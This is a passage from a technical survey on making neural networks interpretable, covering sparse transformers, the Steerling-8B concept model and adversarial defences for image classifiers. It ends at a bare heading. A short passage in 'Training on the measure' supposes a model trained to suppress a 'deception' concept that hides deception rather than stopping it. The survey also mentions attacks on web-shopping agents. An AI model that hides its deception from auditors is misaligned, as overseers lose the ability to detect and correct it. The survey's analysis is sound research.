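Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and, he suspects, less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues' circuits may therefore be somewhat better than his, but they acknowledge that theirs fall short of a stricter test, in which the deleted nodes take values from other inputs and the answer must stay the same. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. His results make the 16-fold figure less informative, since some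 of the circuits behind it may not describe what the models do. They don't undermine the bracket prediction, because it came true in a complete model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In a sparse model, a researcher can skip circuits and ask what a single connection is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this question:

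1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, and have it write up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters.
3. For each rule, restore the weight only where the rule holds, then only where it doesn't.

A weight passes if restoring it where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because restoring the weight everywhere would repair all of the damage. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens repaired all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

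Rules can fit the text they came from by luck, so the researchers tested them again on ten new samples and counted a weight only if it passed reliably.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

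These percentages cover only non-zero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match either column. Switching the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. The weights that mattered most were the easiest to explain, and about a quarter of them passed reliably in the sparse models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so people can explain most of a sparse model's parameters. This is true but proves little, since it would also apply to a network that had only zeros and did nothing. A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the rules refer to a single token or its neighbours, and none can express a condition like "inside an open string", which the quotation circuit has to track. Some weights may have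 failed because their purpose was too complicated for such a rule.

### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics chips are fast at multiplying matrices in solid blocks and waste nearly all of that work when a matrix has only a few scattered non-zero weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software could recover some of the loss, but the researchers argue that even a purpose-built chip couldn't close the gap, because the wiring to route each weight separately takes up space.

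They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, especially in the more complex tasks. Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The researchers conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A forum post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach", but one the team accepts because it produces clean circuits. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in larger dense models.

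### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

*Bridges* are meant to connect sparse models directly to dense ones. Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model and train a sparse one with the same number of layers. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and vice versa. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's output and that of hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other.

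If the two models compute in the same way, changing a readable node in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, they took code with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

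Bridges make the method an add-on again, because the dense model runs exactly as before if we delete the sparse model and the bridges. The sparse model's interpretability is built in, but the dense model, which people would actually use, gains none of it. Faithfulness is also in question again, because the sparse model could reach the same answers in a different way. Bridges guard against this better than comparing final outputs would, since the models must agree at every layer. But training covers only hybrids that switch between the two models once, and the evidence so far comes from two behaviours of one four-layer model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a complement to post-hoc analysis. It lists two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are to extract sparse circuits from dense models and to find more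 efficient ways of training for interpretability.

Later work tries to get sparse connections without training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with a product AB of two sparse ones, so each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They report that this takes less than 1% of the data that rival methods need and gives circuits with fewer connections, including in a 27-billion-parameter model in which they replaced one matrix. The method is also an add-on, since the original weights remain available. Its main results are counts of units and connections, and a unit with few connections may still have no meaning that a person could name.

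Dense models may also be less tangled than researchers who train sparse models assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that circuits built from the ordinary neurons of dense models are as sparse as those built from SAE entries. That would weaken the case for sparse training, although even a small circuit can consist of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

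### Limiting activity instead of connections

A constraint that takes less compute leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried a mild form of it in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual activation function with x × softmax(x), which multiplies each neuron's value by its share of the layer's total after exponentiation. If four neurons have values 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first has a share of about 0.87 and the others about 0.04 each, so their outputs are about 3.5 and 0.04 respectively. A strong neuron keeps most of its value and weak ones shrink to almost zero, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

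In randomised and blinded tests, people found that substantially more neurons seemed to respond to something they could name, with little or no loss in the model's performance. But the weak activations don't disappear, and a later layer can still use them. According to *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), the Anthropic researchers themselves noted that lower activity can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them.

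In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models that, at every layer except the last two, keep the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations and set the rest to zero. A TopK SAE uses the same rule, but here it applies to the model's own activations, so there is no second network whose dictionary might miss a concept or change between training runs. The researchers found a neuron associated with work, amplified the neuron to make the model write about work, and traced how it had formed during training.

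They describe these models as largely on par with ordinary ones in accuracy, but their results don't support this. The table compares their largest models, which have 24 layers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 64.1% | 32.6% |
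| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 53.2% | 52.3% |

The two models score about the same only on Winogrande, where both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the easy science questions, most of which offer four answers, the TopK model has almost none of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

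The limit may do less harm if it applies only to the feed-forward layers. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested this in a five-layer model trained on children's stories, with no limit on the residual stream. In their main model, each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 are active at a time. These neurons scored 0.87 on an automatic labelling test of the kind used for SAE entries, against 0.61 for those of a dense model with the same loss. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 doesn't reduce accuracy if the layer also becomes about 2.3 times as wide. That takes far fewer extra resources than sparse weights do, but the estimate comes from very small models. They also report circuits with a median of 12 neurons, but they found these by setting all the other neurons to zero, the same procedure that gave Drori misleading results.

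A model whose units are already known can also be used to test add-on tools. The same researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of their layers and measured how closely each recovered the directions in which the real neurons write. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, although the SAE had the right dictionary size and number of active entries.

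## Language models trained on labelled concepts

After sparse training, researchers still have to work out what each neuron or connection means. A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts, but it needs labelled examples of each one, and a general language model may have to write about almost anything. Some researchers therefore kept to narrow tasks. In 2025, Sun and colleagues built concept-bottleneck language models for tasks such as sorting news articles and telling good reviews from bad ones. ChatGPT supplied the concepts, which for news were categories such as sport and business. A person can check such a short list, but the list is of little use for a model that also has to write code or explain a contract.

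Guide Labs extended the approach to general text with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company promises that users can trace anything the model writes to its input, to concepts they can understand and to its training data.

### Naming the concepts before training

Madsen and colleagues needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, so they had other language models write them:

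1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and have a language model called Mistral-Small tag each one with 10 to 15 phrases about its subject, purpose and tone.
2. Group the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, and discard about 17,000 clusters whose tags don't belong together.
3. Have Mistral-Small name and describe each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates. This leaves over 33,000 concepts.
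4. Train a smaller network to predict which concepts a passage contains, and use it to label all 11 billion passages of the training text.

Mistral-Small then rated how strongly each concept was present in its passage, from 1 to 5. Labels that the smaller network gave to new passages averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although their instructions to Mistral-Small define 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. Mistral-Small also wrote the tags and the names, so its ratings are not an independent check. People who rated small samples from the earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 higher.

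The researchers also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people who saw only these lists judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were borderline in 27% and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

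This is decent evidence that Mistral-Small names word lists well, though the 34 concepts rated are only about one in a thousand. The study did not involve Steerling-8B. The ratings show that a name fits the labelled text, but the model could still learn something else under that name.

### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting tokens that have been replaced with a mask marker. It generates text one block of 64 masked tokens at a time, filling in its most confident predictions first. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask provides a trained baseline for scoring inputs. The concept labels don't require a diffusion model, and the researchers also used them to train ordinary left-to-right models.

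At each position, the transformer produces a representation h. An ordinary model sends h straight to the readout, which holds a row of weights W_y for each token y and gives that token the score h·W_y. Steerling-8B first passes h through a *concept module*, which divides it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is the sum k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where kᵢ is how strongly the model detects concept i, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is that concept's direction. The unknown part û has the same form, but its roughly 101,000 concepts have no labels, and training determines what they encode. The residual ε is what remains. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

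The readout is linear, so the score splits the same way, into k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y. Suppose the model gives the word "goal" a score of 3.0. It detects "football" with strength 0.9, and the football direction multiplied by the weights for "goal" gives 2.0, so "football" contributes 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to the score. The table shows the other contributions and the effect of setting "football" to zero.

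| Part of the score for "goal" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Football" (known concept) | 1.8 | 0 |
| "News reporting" (known concept) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The score falls by exactly 1.8, as the explanation predicts. But "goal" doesn't necessarily become less likely, because the edit changes the scores of other words too. If "match" scored 2.5 and got 2.2 of that from "football", its score would fall to 0.3, and "goal" would lead it by 0.9 instead of 0.5. A user who wants to know why the model chose one word over another has to compare the contributions to both.

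### Four losses

An exact sum doesn't make the parts meaningful. Training therefore minimises the total of four losses, each of which guards against a different failure:

- The language-modelling loss penalizes wrong guesses at the masked tokens. Without it, the model could recognise concepts but couldn't write.
- The concept loss penalizes differences between the concepts the model detects and the labels. Without it, nothing would tie a concept's direction to its name.
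- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts. It stops the residual from taking over the prediction.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts. It discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones, although it detects only linear relationships.

The labels apply to a whole passage rather than to single tokens, so the concept loss combines the model's detections across tokens, treating each as a separate chance to find the concept. If the model detects "football" with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three masked tokens, the combined value for the passage is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.93, so one confident detection is enough to give the passage a high value. A concept that the labelling network missed counts as absent, so the model is trained on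 that network's mistakes.

The language-modelling loss can also cause concept leakage, as in image bottlenecks. To limit this, the researchers replaced the detected concepts with the correct ones during training, at every step at first and then half of the time, before phasing this out in a final stage on 150 billion tokens. In tests on a smaller model, phasing it out early didn't affect how well the model wrote or answered questions, but it made the model's concepts match their names much less well. The words that each concept's direction favoured scored about 2.6 out of 5 for fitting its name, compared with 3.7 when the replacement continued half of the time. Two models can therefore be equally capable while one is much easier to interpret, which supports making interpretability a training goal.

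### Taking the module out

Because the residual is h minus the other two parts, the three parts always add up to h. Deleting the concept module from the finished model and connecting the transformer straight to the readout would therefore give the same predictions. In Koh and colleagues' image classifiers, deleting the concepts would break the only path to the label. The edit to "football" works only if the residual stays at 0.1. If the module recalculated the residual after the edit, it would rise to 1.9 and the score would return to 3.0.

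The residual lets through anything the concepts miss, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the module's effect when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The exact sum is not unique to this module, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the same representation would also give one if its reconstruction error counted as one of the parts.

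The built-in property is how training arranges h. The concept loss changes the transformer's weights, so labelled directions should account for more of h than they would in an ordinary model. The reconstruction and independence losses don't change those weights, because they adjust only the part of the module that produces û. Training also randomly removes some of the residual, which tends to make the model depend on it less.

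To measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts, Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the known, unknown and residual contributions, ignoring their signs, and calculate what fraction of the total comes from the first two. The average is 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. In the "goal" example, the fraction would be 2.9 out of 3.0, or 97%, with labelled concepts contributing 73% of the total. The published averages don't separate labelled concepts from unknown ones, so the base model's average share from labelled concepts alone must be lower than 87.6%, perhaps much lower.

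Ignoring the signs can also overstate the concepts' share of the score. Suppose the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1. The concepts cancel out, so the whole score of 1 comes from the residual, but by this measure the concepts account for 10 out of 11, or 91%.

Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the residual out of a model with 1.5 billion weights. This raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but accuracy at choosing a plausible ending for a text fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would get 25%, and they kept the residual. Their result suggests that a strict bottleneck for general text would still reduce accuracy, even with three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one.

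People can name the unlabelled concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. These names have the same standing as labels for SAE entries.

### The transformer underneath

The concept module comes after the transformer, which contains most of the model's weights and does most of its computation. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain the transformer in full. The module can show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer detected football or what else it computed.

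This limits what a contribution can explain. Suppose the transformer produced "goal" by copying it from an earlier sentence. If the resulting representation also points in the football direction, the module will still attribute part of the score to "football". The attribution would be arithmetically correct, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the topic led the model to produce "goal".

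Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients to attribute its output to the input, following a path from the mask marker to the actual word. Both ends of this path are within the model's training distribution. Madsen and colleagues say the points in between are too, but these are blends of a mask and a word, and training used only one or the other. The scores are also complete in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, so they can still mislead about the effect of a small change to the input.

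The third promise, tracing outputs to training data, relies on a search for similar passages. The module averages the representation of a piece of output, and a second network translates this average into the format of a separate text-matching model. A search then finds the nearest of 11 billion stored passages. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages caused the output. The search is an added layer, because removing it would not affect what the model writes.

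Users can also steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the transformer's activations at several layers. They can't predict the result from the exact sum, because later layers transform what they added. After the main training run, steering often failed, and roughly a third of concepts never activated at any strength, a problem Madsen and colleagues link to rarer concepts. They then briefly trained the model to respond to steering. On a test that rates the concept's presence and the text's quality from 0 to 2 each, scores rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for the concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for quality.

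Naming the concept in the prompt, which they tried before the extra training, scored 0.91 and 1.59. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 1.156 for prompting and 1.148 for the improved steering. Steering produces more of the concept than prompting does, but the text is clearly worse, and prompting needs no special model.

### Does the cost grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, making four families. For each family, they trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets. They conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that does not grow with scale.

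The module's overhead probably does shrink in one respect as models grow. The concept list stays the same length, so the module takes up 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, about 4% in Steerling-8B, and under 1% in the largest models. Prediction loss also fell faster with added computing power in the model families with concepts than in those without. Among left-to-right models, the fitted curves imply that 100 times as much computing power would cut the loss by 28% with concepts and 24% without. Madsen and colleagues don't take this to mean that concepts help, because the concept list gives the smallest models more weights than they use well, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper.

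They describe the study as covering a thousandfold range of computing, which is true only if it includes Steerling-8B itself. The computing budgets span a factor of 17 for models without concepts and 31 for models with them, and the two ranges overlap by only about a factor of ten. No 8-billion-weight model trained on the same data without concepts is available for comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that the penalty for adding concepts doesn't grow quickly among small models, but much weaker evidence about large ones.

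The fitted curve for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a fairly good prediction for a run with about 250 times the largest budget in the study, although the model did worse than predicted.

The best-known result compares Steerling-8B with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on two sets of tests, one for base models and one for models trained to follow instructions.

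| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower, which fits the claim that it comes within roughly 10%. After instruction training, which produces the version most people would use, the gap is about 26%. Neither figure measures the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data, design and amount of computing. For example, Steerling-8B was trained on little mathematics or code in its main run, and Madsen and colleagues blame an overly aggressive masking schedule for some of its early weakness.

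Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become more interpretable with scale. All four of their measures improved with computing power among the small models. But in Steerling-8B's main run, the independence loss rose sharply in the last third, as the known and unknown concepts began to overlap. Later training reduced it from 1.91 to 1.55, and instruction training then raised it to 2.86. They present the 1.55 as better than predicted, since a fit based on computing power alone predicted 2.16. Their other fit, which uses model size and training tokens separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62.

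### Training on the measure

Three of the four interpretability measures closely follow the training losses. Two are the concept and independence losses, calculated on new text. The third, the concepts' share of the score, rises as the reconstruction loss falls. Good results on these measures show that the training worked and carried over to new text, but can't show that the losses defined interpretability correctly.

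For the fourth measure, Mistral-Small rates how well the words that each concept's direction favours most fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B averages 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues stress that no loss trains for this directly, which was true of the main run, but the later steering training added a loss that rewards the model for producing a concept's characteristic words. The score had already reached 3.73 before that training, so most of the match did not come from the added loss, and this is the best evidence of the four. It would be stronger with a different judge, since Mistral-Small also wrote the names.

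A general objection to training on a measure is that the measure then stops being useful evidence. Suppose auditors look for dishonesty by checking whether a "deception" concept is active, and a developer then trains the model to keep that concept inactive. The model can do this by deceiving less or by representing deception in some other way. The concept's activation falls in both cases, so auditors can't use it to tell which happened.

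OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before its answer, from automated graders. This avoids the problem because a grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward a model for making it look good.

An outside reader raised the objection against Guide Labs in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*. The reader describes the module as essentially a sparse autoencoder and worries that training it to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is partly right, because the transformer may have selected the word by other means, but the concepts do affect the score in the last step, at least if the residual stays fixed.

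The labels give Steerling-8B some protection against the worst form of the problem. They record what a passage is about, so training rewards the model for detecting "fraud" in a text about fraud, not for hiding it. But this also makes the concepts less useful to an auditor, who wants to know whether the model intends to commit fraud. Only eight of the labels cover categories relevant to alignment. Madsen and colleagues suggest that later training could reward a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions. That would reward keeping unwelcome concepts out of the labelled part, and the readings would then be much weaker evidence of what the model was doing.

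Better evidence would come from tests that training didn't use. Someone could set "football" to zero and check whether a probe can still find football in the unknown part and the residual. If it can, the edit removed only the labelled copy. Outsiders can run the model, as Morishige did on a local machine (*Can You See What's Inside?*). Repeating the scaling study would be harder, because Guide Labs didn't include the training code in the release.

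## Defences placed around a finished classifier

An image classifier can come with explanations of its answers and still be wrong when someone slightly alters its input. Defences placed around a finished classifier are meant to prevent such errors without retraining it. A *detector* refuses inputs that look suspicious, a *purifier* cleans each input before it reaches the classifier, and *randomized smoothing* runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. These defences suit a company that bought its classifier or can only access it over the internet. Most detectors and purifiers that researchers have tested closely turned out much weaker than their designers believed. Smoothing has a proof of robustness, but it covers only small changes to the input.

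### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A detector gives each input a score, such as its distance from similar images the network has already processed. The designer compares the scores of ordinary images with those of known adversarial examples and picks a threshold between them. The system rejects any input that scores above the threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

When attacks are rare, most of the images a detector rejects can be harmless. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 images, it stops 95 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 4,995 ordinary images, so about 98% of the images it rejects are harmless.

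A more serious problem is that an attacker may be able to remove any difference between adversarial examples and ordinary images that a detector could use. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combined defences gave little more protection than their individual parts, and that images altered to defeat one defence often worked against others.

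### Cleaning the input first

A purifier g alters the image x before the classifier f labels it, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Simple purifiers compress the image as a JPEG, blur it or reduce the number of colours. More complex ones use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Their designers assume that adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural images and that the model can move them back into that range. PixelDefend, for example, searches near the input for the image to which its generative model assigns the highest probability.

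Later purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works in three steps:

1. Mix the input x with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise z to get √α x + √(1 − α) z, where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower α means more noise.
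2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from that noise level until no noise is left.
3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern, and the denoising is meant to rebuild a natural image. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones. But noise also makes cats harder to tell from dogs, so the designer has to compromise on how much to add. According to *NADD* (2026), diffusion purifiers often use low noise levels to keep ordinary images usable, which limits their robustness to strong attacks.

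Nie and colleagues initially reported that DiffPure outperformed adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. DiffPure's robust accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage reached 36 points against types of attack that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. If these results had held up, a removable filter would have protected a classifier better than adversarial training did.

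### Hiding the gradient

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient towards inputs that increase the classifier's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more stable.

Suppose a classifier with a single input x answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" otherwise, and a purifier first rounds x to the nearest tenth. A tiny change in x almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. But moving x from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, and the answer from "cat" to "dog". Without the purifier, the attacker would have had to move x to 0.5, so the purifier has made the classifier easier to fool on this input.

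Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that defences commonly relied on hiding the gradient. Some hid it with steps like rounding, some with randomness, and some with computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The claims for the other two held up, and both of these defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

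The designers of PixelDefend, one of the seven, had claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Another group had proposed five image transformations, including JPEG compression, and reported accuracy above 60% on ImageNet for the best of them, but this fell to zero.

Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, made an adversarially trained classifier less robust. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier had learned to resist only a weak attack. The original results already showed signs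 of the problem, because adversarial examples made for a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access to the defended network should have cut it further.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack after the defence is complete. Athalye and colleagues argue that every proposed defence needs such a test, because it has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a single successful attack is enough to refute a defence. They also argue that a classifier is no more robust if a defence only slows the attacker down, for example by making an adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one.

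Adaptive attacks became the standard test, but designing a good one is difficult. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that these tests cannot be automated. Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore convincing only if enough effort went into designing it.

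DiffPure's designers tested it adaptively too. Calculating the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so they used a method that needs less but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated gradients more directly, using a shortened version of the denoising process when memory ran out. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The first three purifiers are diffusion models or closely related models, and DISCO uses a different kind of network.

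| Purifier | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the better attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure still gives real protection against this attack, since an undefended classifier would get almost everything wrong. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient, and measured robust accuracy of about 41% to 46% for versions of DiffPure with 100 denoising steps when the attack used the full gradient. This agreement makes the lower figures fairly credible. They put DiffPure behind adversarial training, reversing the original comparison. The most robust trained classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) keeps 75.3% accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes, though in a different standard test.

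DiffPure's remaining robustness may come from randomness rather than from cleaning the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes it largely to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a change that works every time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often weaken or redirect it. Diffusion purifiers are also slow, and *Keep It Real* (2025) calls the computation they need a major drawback. It also repeats the warning that a defence isn't robust just because its gradient is hard to compute.

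Recent attacks don't always stay within a fixed limit per pixel. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers against smooth changes spread over large areas of the image, which are harder for a denoiser to distinguish from natural image content than fine-grained noise is. A version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's own purifier did much better, including against images altered to defeat the DiffPure version. Other researchers have often overturned such results, so this one needs an independent test.

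Simple purifiers still fail much as they did in 2018. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. A seller who wants to mislead a shopping agent has a strong incentive to find out which filter it uses. The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are imprecise, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

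### A guarantee from a noisy vote

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact size for the following procedure:

1. Make many copies of the image and add separate Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in every copy.
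2. Run the classifier f on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or no answer if the vote is too close.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all of them. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change smaller than R, the *certified radius*, can alter which class is most common:

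R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ, but when δ is small compared with σ the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two classes, the leading class's share of that classifier's votes falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift and Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the leading share from 90% to 75% at worst,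 and a shift of at least 0.64 is needed to lower it to 50%.

The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size, and a stronger attack can't refute it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

p_A and p_B have to be estimated by sampling. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 4σ. The calculation took 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

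A prediction without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can raise that share, because a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie.

A radius of 0.64 allows one colour value to change by 163 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 values to change by about 5 each. The CIFAR-10 attacks on DiffPure could change all 3,072 values in an image by 8 each, for a total size of 1.74. A certificate of 0.64 therefore doesn't cover those attacks, even though people would hardly notice the changes.

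### Supplying the tolerance to noise

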